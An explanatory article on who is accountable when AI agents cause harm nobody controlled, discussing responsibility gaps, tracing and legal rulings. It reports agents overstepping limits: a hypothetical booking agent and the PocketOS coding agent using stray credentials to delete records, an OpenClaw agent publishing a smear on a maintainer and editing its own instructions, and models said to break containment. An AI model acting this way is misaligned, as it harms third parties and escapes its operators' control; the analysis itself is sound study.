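# Accountability for AI behavior that no one in the deployment chain can control

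## The argument from control and five answers to it

Accountability for uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI) behavior is a problem in law, moral philosophy and public policy. It arises when an AI system causes harm that the company that trained it, the company that deployed it and the person who gave it a task all failed to predict or prevent. People ordinarily answer for what they could control. A driver, for example, answers for speeding, but usually not for a brake failure that no inspection would have revealed. If nobody could control what an AI system did, it is not obvious who, if anyone, should answer for the damage.

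The problem is most acute for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act on outside systems (sending email, spending money, editing a database) without a person approving each step. The designer of a vending machine decides in advance what every button does, but nobody does this for an agent. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats it as characteristic of modern AI that developers and deployers do not entirely determine its behavior beforehand.

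In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer in the law. That July, however, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. Its overall conclusion is that the common law can already handle them, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind the statement. Even so, the Law Gazette reported, the statement accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge where an autonomous system's decisions make causation hard to prove.

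### The deployment chain

Several parties handle a model before it affects anyone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four positions in this chain.

The developer trains the model. It is familiar with the model's limitations and known failure modes and can change the model by further training, but it does not know what other firms will use it for. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and sets its instructions and permissions, such as which files it can read and which systems it can write to. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, but they adapt the model to the settings where harm happens. One chain may contain several deployers. The user gives the agent its task. Users understand best what they want done and what would happen if it went wrong, but they may know nothing of weaknesses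 that the developer found in testing. The third party, whom Reed and colleagues call the "recipient", experiences the effects but had no part in producing them. The EU's AI Act uses different terms, calling the developer of a system its "provider" and whoever uses it the "deployer".

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may never learn of a risk. Firms keep it confidential, the firm that created it did not notice it, or it comes from the way several firms' components interact and shows up only once the agent is at work. A developer that withholds a known fault leaves the user ignorant, but it can hardly claim that nobody knew. When a fault exists only in the combination of components, however, each firm could test its own part thoroughly and find nothing.

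They also separate goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which lets the agent work out how to reach the user's goal. The agent's choice of means causes most of the surprises.

### The booking agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a travel firm licenses it to build a booking agent, which the firm instructs to find, book and change trips for its customers. A customer asks the agent for two nights at a small hotel, but the hotel's reservation system returns an error. While looking for a way around the error, the agent finds a password in the travel firm's files that hotel staff had sent the firm for another purpose. It logs in and completes the booking after deleting the entries that seem to be causing the error, which are the hotel's records of every reservation for the season.

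Nobody told the agent to delete anything. The developer had never heard of the hotel, the travel firm had forgotten about the password, and the customer wanted a room. The hotel now cannot match arriving guests to rooms, and it wants to know who will pay.

The hotel case is plausible. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment (a copy of a system used to test changes). According to Brinsa, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's production database. Unlike the hotel, PocketOS had chosen to use the agent that harmed it. Herbosch distinguishes victims by how much say they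 had, contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

To ask who is "responsible" for the hotel's loss is to run several questions together.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need only be possible, but without that possibility Bovens sees only a non-committal provision of information. If the developer posts a candid write-up of the deletion on its website, it is being transparent, but it is accountable only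 once a court or a regulator can question it and it may face consequences for its answers.

This definition does not mention control. The actor has to justify its own conduct, so a court can ask the travel firm why the password was left there, whether or not the firm could have controlled what the agent did with it.

To be morally responsible for something is to be a fit target for praise or blame for it. Causing it is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion. If the person had no reason to expect an explosion, they still caused it, but blaming them seems inappropriate. The customer in the booking case, who set off the deletion by asking for a room, is in much the same position.

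Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, with or without blame. It takes several forms.

Under negligence law, a person is liable if they owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The hotel would have to show what a careful developer or travel firm would have done differently, which can be difficult. An essay in Noema argues that under current American law, AI developers are liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury.

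Strict liability holds people liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts a driver's duty not to injure people carelessly with a dynamite blaster's duty not to injure them at all. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes two versions. In one, commercial sellers are liable for injuries from defective products. In the other, people are liable for harm from unusual activities that stay highly risky even with reasonable care. Both versions cover only foreseeable uses or foreseeable harms. According to Whittaker, strict product liability in England currently covers AI only inside something tangible, such as a robot, so it probably would not cover the booking agent.

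Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer pays for what an employee does in the course of the job. An AI agent somewhat resembles an employee, and *Insuring emerging risks* treats extending the doctrine to AI agents as plausible. Whittaker reports that the UK taskforce rejected this extension for English law because an AI system is not a legal person. Under English law, an employer can still be liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using an AI system.

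### What control consists of

To control an agent, a person has to know what it might do, be able to change that, and be able to stop it in time. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a condition separate from control, though some count it as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. With AI agents the two are hard to separate in practice, since a firm rarely guards against an action it has not foreseen.

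Suppose the developer of the booking agent's model knew from testing that the model sometimes uses passwords it comes across. The developer still could not have removed this password from the travel firm's files. The travel firm could have removed it in a minute but did not know that it mattered. Either might also have had a way to halt the agent, but a deletion takes a second or two, and halting the agent afterwards gives no control over the deletion.

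All of this concerns steering, which means changing what a model does through training, instructions or permissions while still running it. Someone who cannot steer a system may still have control over its use, the power to decide whether it runs at all. The EU's AI Act draws on this power by requiring users to suspend a system when there is reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues read this duty as absolute, although they read most of the duties the Act places on users as duties of care. In the booking case, the developer could have withheld the model, the travel firm could have kept human clerks, and the customer could have telephoned, but the hotel had no say in whether the agent was used.

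Steering comes in degrees: an actor steers a behavior to the extent that the actor's choices change its probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, built a measure of blame on this idea. Take the action *a* that someone chose and an alternative *b*. Then

δ = max(0, Pr(harm if *a*) − Pr(harm if *b*))

is how much likelier the choice made the harm. In one of their examples a bystander stands next to a lever. Five people will die whatever the bystander does. A sixth dies for certain if the bystander does nothing, and with probability 0.2 if the bystander pulls the lever. A bystander who does nothing bears no blame for the five, and for the sixth δ is 0.8. Cost then comes in as a mitigating factor, because people do not usually blame a man for failing to save another at the price of his own life:

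blame = δ × (N − max(0, cost of *b* − cost of *a*)) / N

Here N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. The degree of blame for *a* is the highest value across the available alternatives.

Suppose the travel firm handles 100,000 bookings a year. The chance that the agent wrecks somebody's records is 1 in 50,000 per booking if it can read all the firm's files, and 1 in 500,000 if it can read only a few. For any single booking, the wide access adds only 18 in a million to the risk. Over the year, the same decision raises the chance of at least one such accident from about 18% to 86%, so δ is 0.68. If narrowing the access costs a quarter of N, the blame comes to 0.51. Not running the agent would have removed the whole 86%, but if giving up that business costs nine tenths of N, the blame for rejecting this alternative is only 0.09, so the firm's blame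 rests on the access it granted. A firm may therefore be unable to predict what its agent will do next and still greatly affect how often it does harm.

The formula uses the probabilities the actor believed in before acting, so a firm that never considered the danger would score zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore assume that the actor's beliefs are reasonable, and a follow-up, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), repeats the suggestion that it may be better to use what the actor ought to have believed.

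### The argument

The argument from control runs as follows.

1. Someone is accountable for an outcome only if they had relevant control over it and relevant knowledge of it.
2. For some acts of capable AI agents, no one had both.
3. So for those acts, no one is accountable.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. Premise 1 draws its support from moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the usual view that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and were suitably aware of what it involved. The premise is much less secure as a claim about liability. Someone who blasts with dynamite has to pay for the damage from a stray rock even if no reasonable precaution would have stopped it, and few people object to this.

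Premise 2 is an empirical claim about agents and the firms behind them. It covers only some acts, and it can be true even when parties in the chain have plenty of knowledge and control between them. Fraser and Suzor, legal scholars whom Reed and colleagues cite, argue that coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. If they are right, a developer that knew and a travel firm that could have acted cannot be combined into one accountable party.

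Much of the argument then depends on what counts as "relevant", starting with knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that an event of exactly this kind could result. Others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Premise 2 is easy to establish on the strict reading, because hardly anyone has relevant knowledge of what an agent will do. It is hard to establish on the loose reading, at least since PocketOS, because anyone who now gives an agent access to live systems has reason to think that it might destroy data nobody asked it to touch. The UK taskforce seems to favor something near the loose reading. It wrote that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI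 system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Many cases will presumably depend on how broadly a court defines "the kind".

Premise 2 also depends on what counts as control. If control over use is enough, then someone had relevant control over every agent that anyone chose to run, and the premise can be defended only on grounds of knowledge. If only steering counts, the premise may well be true of some acts.

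There are five main answers to the argument. Some are compatible, since a person can think both that the hotel should get its money and that nobody deserves blame.

- One is to accept the conclusion, as Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, do for certain arrangements of people, systems and institutions in which, they argue, no amount of effort can achieve accountability.
- Another is to deny premise 2, on the ground that someone in the chain always had enough control, if only through an earlier choice such as the decision to launch (philosophers call this move tracing).
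- Premise 1 can also give way for liability alone, so that the travel firm or the developer owes the hotel compensation even if neither could have prevented the deletion.
- Some people take the conclusion as a reason not to use such systems at all: if nobody could answer for what an agent does, nobody should run it.
- The remaining answer is to look for an accountable party in the AI system itself, since it was the agent, and no human being, that settled on deletion as the means.

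## The view that accountability fails when no one has control

People who accept the conclusion of the argument from control rarely welcome it. They think that ideas about responsibility developed for older machines no longer fit, and that courts and regulators who keep applying them will punish people for things they could not control. They see this gap in accountability as a reason to write new rules.

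### Machines that learn on the job

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with ordinary machines, for which he thinks the usual rules of responsibility work. The operating manual sets out what a machine will do, and whoever runs it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the maker, because nobody expects candles to explode.

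No one can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while it works. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may have used a sound algorithm, perhaps one that provably settles on the shortest average wait. But the system has been changing its parameters since it went into service, so the manufacturer could not predict or prevent this wait.

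Matthias sees the elevator as one stage in a gradual loss of control. The programmer of a conventional program can inspect every line and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designer can only test it from outside and infer what it has learned. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and adjusts to the results. If it keeps learning in service, the tests go out of date, and the designer has to allow some errors because the system cannot learn without making them. An autonomous agent also acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not hear about a fault until long after the damage. The programmer changes from a coder into a creator of what Matthias calls "software organisms", and part of the control passes to the environment in which they operate.

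The booking agent fits this description even if it learns nothing after launch. An error message from the hotel and a forgotten password in the travel firm's files shaped what it did, and the developer had seen neither.

Having a person check every decision would restore control, but Matthias thinks this often defeats the purpose of using the machine. His examples include a system that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. If every such place had an expert to check the results, nobody would need the system. Other machines have better information than the people watching them, or act too fast for anyone to step in.

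Society can then either stop using these machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Matthias considers the first option unrealistic because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. He calls for changes in moral practice and legislation to address the gap. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) later proposed criteria for holding machines themselves responsible in a purely legal sense.

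The size of the gap depends on how much control responsibility requires, and Matthias requires a lot. He grants that a manufacturer may know that, say, 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but he argues that such figures do not help settle responsibility because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, since changing the odds of harm is enough for blame on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. A travel firm that gives its agent needlessly wide access bears some responsibility, even though it cannot predict which booking will go wrong. Matthias's gap then covers only the harm that still happens after everyone has reduced the odds as far as they reasonably could.

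His claim that society cannot do without the machines is also more plausible for some machines than for others. A clinic with no pathologist may have no real alternative to automated diagnosis, but the travel firm could have kept its clerks.

It is also not always alarming when nobody is responsible. Matthias himself describes a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals from Earth take 20 minutes to reach it. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. But the people who ran the vehicle were also the ones who lost it, whereas the hotel lost its records to somebody else's agent. If nobody is responsible, the hotel bears the loss unless some rule makes another party pay. Matthias gives little attention to such rules because he mostly discusses moral and legal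 responsibility as one thing.

Goetze (2022) accepts that perhaps no human is blameworthy for the harms that autonomous systems cause, but argues that computing professionals still have a moral obligation to take responsibility for those harms.

### Many hands

Matthias's programmer loses control to a machine, but control can also be lost among people. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers, and she revisited them with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. The first, "many hands", is the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility for an outcome that many people contributed to. The second is software developers' habit of dismissing "bugs" as unavoidable. The third is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the fourth is that firms own software without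 accepting liability for it.

The hotel could encounter all four in one exchange of letters. The travel firm might reply that it only used the developer's model, and that the agent did it. The developer might reply that every model makes mistakes and that its license excludes liability for them.

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies the four barriers to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose failures killed and injured patients in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a single error seldom causes a computer-related disaster, so tracing the events behind one usually leads in many directions.

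"Many hands" describes a different situation from Matthias's. The people involved may together have all the control they need, while none of them has enough to be fairly blamed for the whole outcome. This problem is also easier to fix, at least in principle, because a rule naming one responsible party in advance would settle who is accountable even if the machine remained just as unpredictable. Cooper and colleagues also discuss ways of weakening the barriers.

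### What regulators take for granted

Reed and colleagues find both problems in regulation. A regulator typically expects a firm to identify a technology's risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. This only works if the firm can foresee what the technology might do and control it. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken both assumptions and also make failures harder to explain afterwards. An agent can give a plausible account of why it acted that may have no connection with the truth.

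The rules can even reward ignorance, because a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence that a regulator can later use against it, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly say it did not know.

This problem is worse because knowledge is split along the deployment chain. A developer can document the known biases in its training data, but it probably cannot tell how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London. The bank could in theory demand the missing information by contract, but confidentiality is an obstacle, and the bank has to know what to ask for. Reed and colleagues conclude that present regulation leaves the user liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. When harm results from a combination of reasonable choices, they think none of the firms is fully morally responsible.

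Of the four regimes examined, data protection law gives the least weight to whether a firm had control. It requires firms to achieve certain outcomes, and it treats an agent's acts as the firm's own because a firm that decides to use an agent has decided how it will process people's data. Regulators have applied this strictly. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece held Clearview AI responsible for the automated collection of more than three billion images of faces. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument.

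These decisions show that "the AI did it" is a poor excuse, but they are weak tests of it. Clearview wanted its system to collect faces, and the Dutch tax authority wanted its system to score applicants. Neither case is much like an agent deleting a hotel's reservations to book a room. It is less clear how a regulator would treat a firm whose agent caused unexpected harm despite careful restrictions.

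UK financial regulation also requires firms to achieve certain outcomes, and it makes senior managers personally responsible for them. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), acknowledged that the regulator may be unable to find a responsible party for what an AI system decides, but left the question to a future reform of liability. Reed and colleagues add that outcome rules are less strict than they appear, because a firm that follows the regulator's guidance can often expect to do no more than put things right for the future. They call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute duty.

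Legislators wrote the rules for online platforms with human users in mind, which left a gap in accountability for AI. When the British regulator Ofcom investigated X, it could examine whether the platform had dealt with the risk of users coming across illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created such images. This gap comes from the wording of a statute, and Parliament could close it without anyone learning to predict what Grok will do.

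The EU's AI Act mostly prescribes processes. A firm that uses an AI system has to show that it monitors the system and has trained its staff, and a regulator can check this without assessing whether anyone is safer as a result. Reed and colleagues point out that such a checklist is only as good as the legislator's guess about what would prevent harm.

Reed and colleagues propose to extend regulation to suppliers. The FCA already requires financial firms to get certain promises from companies to which they outsource computing, and it could do the same for AI, although developers will probably resist making promises about behavior they cannot predict. The Treasury could also designate the largest AI companies as "critical third parties" to the financial system, which would put them under direct supervision. Microsoft, which would presumably be a candidate, funded the research. The researchers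 also want firms to share far more information and regulators to monitor agents in real time, almost certainly with AI systems of their own.

Where the rules require something like reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. In the booking case, a clerk who wiped a season's reservations to get past an error message would plainly fall short, so the travel firm would be in breach however carefully it had set up the agent. Reed and colleagues accept this result, since firms already live with the risk that an employee might go rogue and will have to do the same with agents.

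Reed and colleagues think that basing accountability on human foresight and control "may become increasingly unworkable", but they do not think accountability is impossible. The problem they describe is a reason to base accountability on something else.

### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

Nguyen and colleagues defend the boldest version of the view, arguing that Nissenbaum's word "barriers" is too optimistic for some cases. They compare being accountable to being a company director. An institution has to create the role of director and give it to someone who can perform it, and expertise alone is not enough. In some arrangements, they argue, nobody available can perform the role of the accountable party, and then "no effort within a persisting configuration can achieve accountability".

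To find out what such arrangements look like, they searched a database of academic literature, screened the 472 results, followed up references and settled on 15 papers. They also reanalyzed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven with a combined social and technical background. From this material they drew 20 conditions in nine categories and turned each condition into a diagnostic question. The questions include whether a specific person in the organization is accountable for bad outcomes, whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed, and whether the person who is formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

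This scheme divides the problem of "many hands" into four conditions. Responsibility can spread within a firm, between firms, or through agents that create further agents, and powerful companies can set the terms on which others may hold them to account. These conditions also reinforce one another. A longer chain makes failures harder to trace and makes it easier for each firm to blame the next. One engineer interviewed for the study compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier.

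Some of the findings have little to do with control. In 20 interview passages, practitioners said they were unaware of, or had no contact with, the professional standards that supposedly apply to them. None of the 15 papers mentioned this.

Nguyen and colleagues then apply their questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run AI agents on their own computers. Their main evidence about what can go wrong is an attack on a software maintainer named Scott Shambaugh.

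### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

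The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and linked to it under the rejected change. The post accused him of prejudice, according to a summary by the programmer Willison (2026). About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion.

At first nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh appealed for its owner to come forward and, with a reader's help, charted its activity on GitHub, the site where the exchange had taken place. In his third post, he reports that the agent had worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which he took as good evidence that it was running by itself.

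The owner got in touch anonymously six days after the attack. (Nguyen and colleagues put the delay at more than a week.) In a statement quoted at length in Shambaugh's fourth post, the owner called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. The owner supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, and when it reported comments on its work, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so no developer saw everything the agent was doing.

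A text file set the agent's personality, describing it as a "scientific programming God" and instructing it not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. This is very close to what Matthias had in mind, a machine that rewrites its own rules while in use, when its operator isn't watching.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Outsiders can't check these estimates because the only available logs are of the agent's public activity.

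### Does the case show that accountability is impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in OpenClaw, but the count is hard to interpret. Three of their questions are whether the AI system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand and learn from consequences. The answer to each would also be no for the booking agent, yet the hotel could still take the travel firm to court. A high score therefore does not show that nobody can answer for a system's behavior. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the count.

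Accountability seems to have failed in this case more because nobody knows who owned the agent than because nobody could control it. The companies behind the models each saw only part of what the agent did. OpenClaw's developers have no central switch for turning agents off, and Fortune (2026) reported that they cannot easily solve the problem of agents acting on their own, since this is what makes the program so attractive. But the owner had a good deal of control and could have written milder instructions, asked to see posts before they went up or shut the agent down. Instead, the owner left it running for six days after the attack. One explanation that Shambaugh thinks likely is that the owner, through negligence or apathy, set up the agent in a way that predictably led to the attack. If so, the owner had both control and knowledge but took little interest in using that control.

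A rule requiring every agent to have an identifiable owner would then help a great deal. Shambaugh calls for one, along with liability for owners and a duty on platforms to enforce the rules. If the owner were known, a court could ask why they had told the agent to respond without checking with them first, demand the private logs, and perhaps settle whether they ordered the attack. Enforcement would be difficult, because someone who runs an open model at home can easily neglect to register it, and Shambaugh notes that the big AI companies' safeguards do nothing about open models on people's own computers. That is presumably why he wants enforcement by platforms, which can refuse accounts to unregistered agents.

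Nguyen and colleagues would probably reply that this supports their point. They say that no effort can succeed while the arrangement persists, and an identification rule changes the arrangement. They also say that some of their conditions are harder to change than others. A firm can fix some with existing tools, for example by deciding who in the organization is responsible for what. Most can be fixed only with new rules or different incentives, which the people who benefit from the present arrangement will resist. Only a few cannot be fixed, because no reform can make an AI system experience punishment or remorse. For those, they write, governance can only "relocate or contain" the problem, by making human beings liable regardless of fault or by restricting the use of such systems.

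This reply is fair, but it leaves a much weaker thesis than the title *No One to Blame* suggests. The claim that no effort will help is true only of efforts that leave the arrangement as it is, and hardly anyone who wants more accountability proposes to leave it unchanged. According to the paper, no reform can change the fact that the software cannot answer for itself, but a court can still question the people who built or ran it.

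An identification rule would not help the hotel, which knows whose agent deleted its records, and it would not have helped PocketOS. In such cases a court can question everyone in the chain, so there is accountability in Bovens's sense, but the court may still find that nobody did anything wrong. That would be a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Such a gap arises only if the firms learned what they reasonably could about the agent's dangers, reduced those dangers as far as they reasonably could, and were still taken by surprise. The owner of MJ Rathbun falls far short of this standard, as does a travel firm that leaves other people's passwords in its files.

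## The view that someone in the chain always had enough control

People who deny premise 2 think the argument from control focuses on the wrong moment. Nobody could steer the booking agent in the second or two it took to delete the hotel's records, but weeks earlier the travel firm had freely chosen to let the agent read its files and act without asking for approval. On this view, whoever makes a decision like that has enough control to be held accountable.

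### The drunk driver

The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver who may be unable to brake in time to avoid a crash. His lack of control at that moment does not excuse him, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew that he would be driving home. He is responsible for the crash because he is responsible for an earlier choice that led to it.

Courts sometimes reason the same way. In 1955 a man with epilepsy had a seizure while driving in Buffalo, and his car killed four children. New York's highest court held in *People v. Decina* (1956) that prosecutors could try him even though he had no control of the car during the seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and drove anyway. If it had been his first seizure, the only earlier choice behind the deaths would have been an ordinary decision to drive. An earlier choice therefore makes someone responsible only if they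 had reason to expect this sort of trouble and were wrong to risk it.

More such choices come before an agent's action than before a car journey. The developer chooses what to reward in training, and a model that is fully rewarded for finishing a task by any means will presumably learn to get around obstacles. The developer also chooses whether to release the model after testing has shown its faults. The travel firm chooses which files and systems to connect to the agent and which actions need a person's approval, while the customer only chooses to ask for a room.

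Brinsa stresses choices about access, arguing that an agent may work out its own steps, but people and organizations supply its power to carry them out. The PocketOS agent broke its explicit safety rules, so the company's instructions failed to control it. But the agent never exceeded the access it had, and the cloud platform carried out the deletion in about nine seconds without asking anyone to confirm. Removing the stray access token or requiring confirmation would have saved the database, even if the agent had still tried to delete it.

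### Philosophers who deny the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) discusses a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon that then inflicts unwarranted harm. The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that the commander had no control over whether the weapon did this. Himmelreich rejects that assumption and takes steps toward the more general claim that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The commander does not pick the weapon's targets, but the harm would not happen without the order to deploy it. If that is enough for control, the managers of the travel firm also had control over the deletion, since they could have kept their clerks.

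However, being able to refrain from an act is not enough to make someone blameworthy for its results. The man who lit Matthias's exploding candle could have left it unlit, and nobody blames him. The commander differs from him because anyone who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill the wrong people. Himmelreich's argument therefore answers the part of premise 2 about control, but not the part about knowledge.

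Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that people who believe in such gaps need to explain when the gaps occur, which he finds surprisingly unclear, and why anyone should worry about them. He tries to defuse what he considers the two main worries, one about the consequences of gaps and one about the rules for fighting wars justly. To show that a gap is worth worrying about, the hotel would need to say what it is still missing once it has its money and a full explanation. It might say that people will keep taking such risks if nobody gets the blame, but having to pay may discourage them just as well.

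Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, makes a broader claim. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that includes asking people for their reasons as well as sanctioning them, and he thinks it can extend to new technology. He may be right, but his argument hardly depends on who controlled what. He is disputing premise 1, and of these three philosophers only Himmelreich directly denies premise 2.

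Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use tracing differently in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The booking agent fails this condition, since no one at the travel firm would have thought a two-night booking worth a season's records. The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person in the history of the system's design and use can understand both what the system is capable of and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

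This is a standard for designers to meet, and a system can fail it. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the model picks up stray passwords but don't think of themselves as answerable to hotels, while the travel firm's manager accepts that she is answerable but doesn't know that models do this. Then no one person satisfies both halves of the condition. The remedy would be to tell the manager, or to give her job to someone better informed, before the agent is deployed. So the account explains what firms have to do to make sure someone has enough control, but it doesn't support the view that someone always had it.

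### The chatbot and the search engine

The best-known legal case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travelers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and asked for the difference.

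Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's description of the argument, but some later accounts, including Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), present it as the airline's own. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website.

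Moffatt still had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been negligent in giving it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this and awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees. He did not spell out what reasonable care would have involved, and he could hardly have done so without information from Air Canada about how its chatbot worked, which the airline had not provided. He came close to treating the wrong answer as proof of carelessness. That seems reasonable for a fare rule, which an airline can check against its own website, but it would be harsh on a firm whose system did something that nobody had thought to check for.

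Two related publishing companies with no relationship to Google's search service brought a case against Google in Germany. They complained that in January 2026 its AI-generated search summaries linked them to scams and subscription traps, and said the system had confused them with unrelated businesses. In a judgment of May 28, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for hosts and search engines. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

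According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the Munich court's written reasons rest on three grounds: the summaries are in Google's own words, they include claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the victims without a remedy. Google was liable even for claims that no human had written. The third ground, however, does not depend on control, because it is a reason to hold someone accountable whether or not they could have prevented the harm.

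The ruling is also narrower than the headlines suggested. It is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 if it does. German courts grant such orders without proof of fault, which a claim for damages would normally require. The larger publisher got eight of the ten prohibitions it had asked for. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google is set to appeal.

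Google knew that its summaries are sometimes wrong, even though it could not have known which search would produce a libel. Schneier cites tests from earlier in the year that found mistakes about 10% of the time. This statistical knowledge is a good basis for tracing, because a company that publishes summaries with that error rate has chosen to publish some false ones. Matthias thought the same kind of knowledge irrelevant in the case of the elevators.

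Schneier would generalize the point by having the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he argues, firms would have every reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper software and escape liability for its mistakes. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't depend on tracing a mistake to something the deployer did wrong. An employer may have to pay for an employee's blunder even if the employer did everything right.

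### What California's statute leaves open

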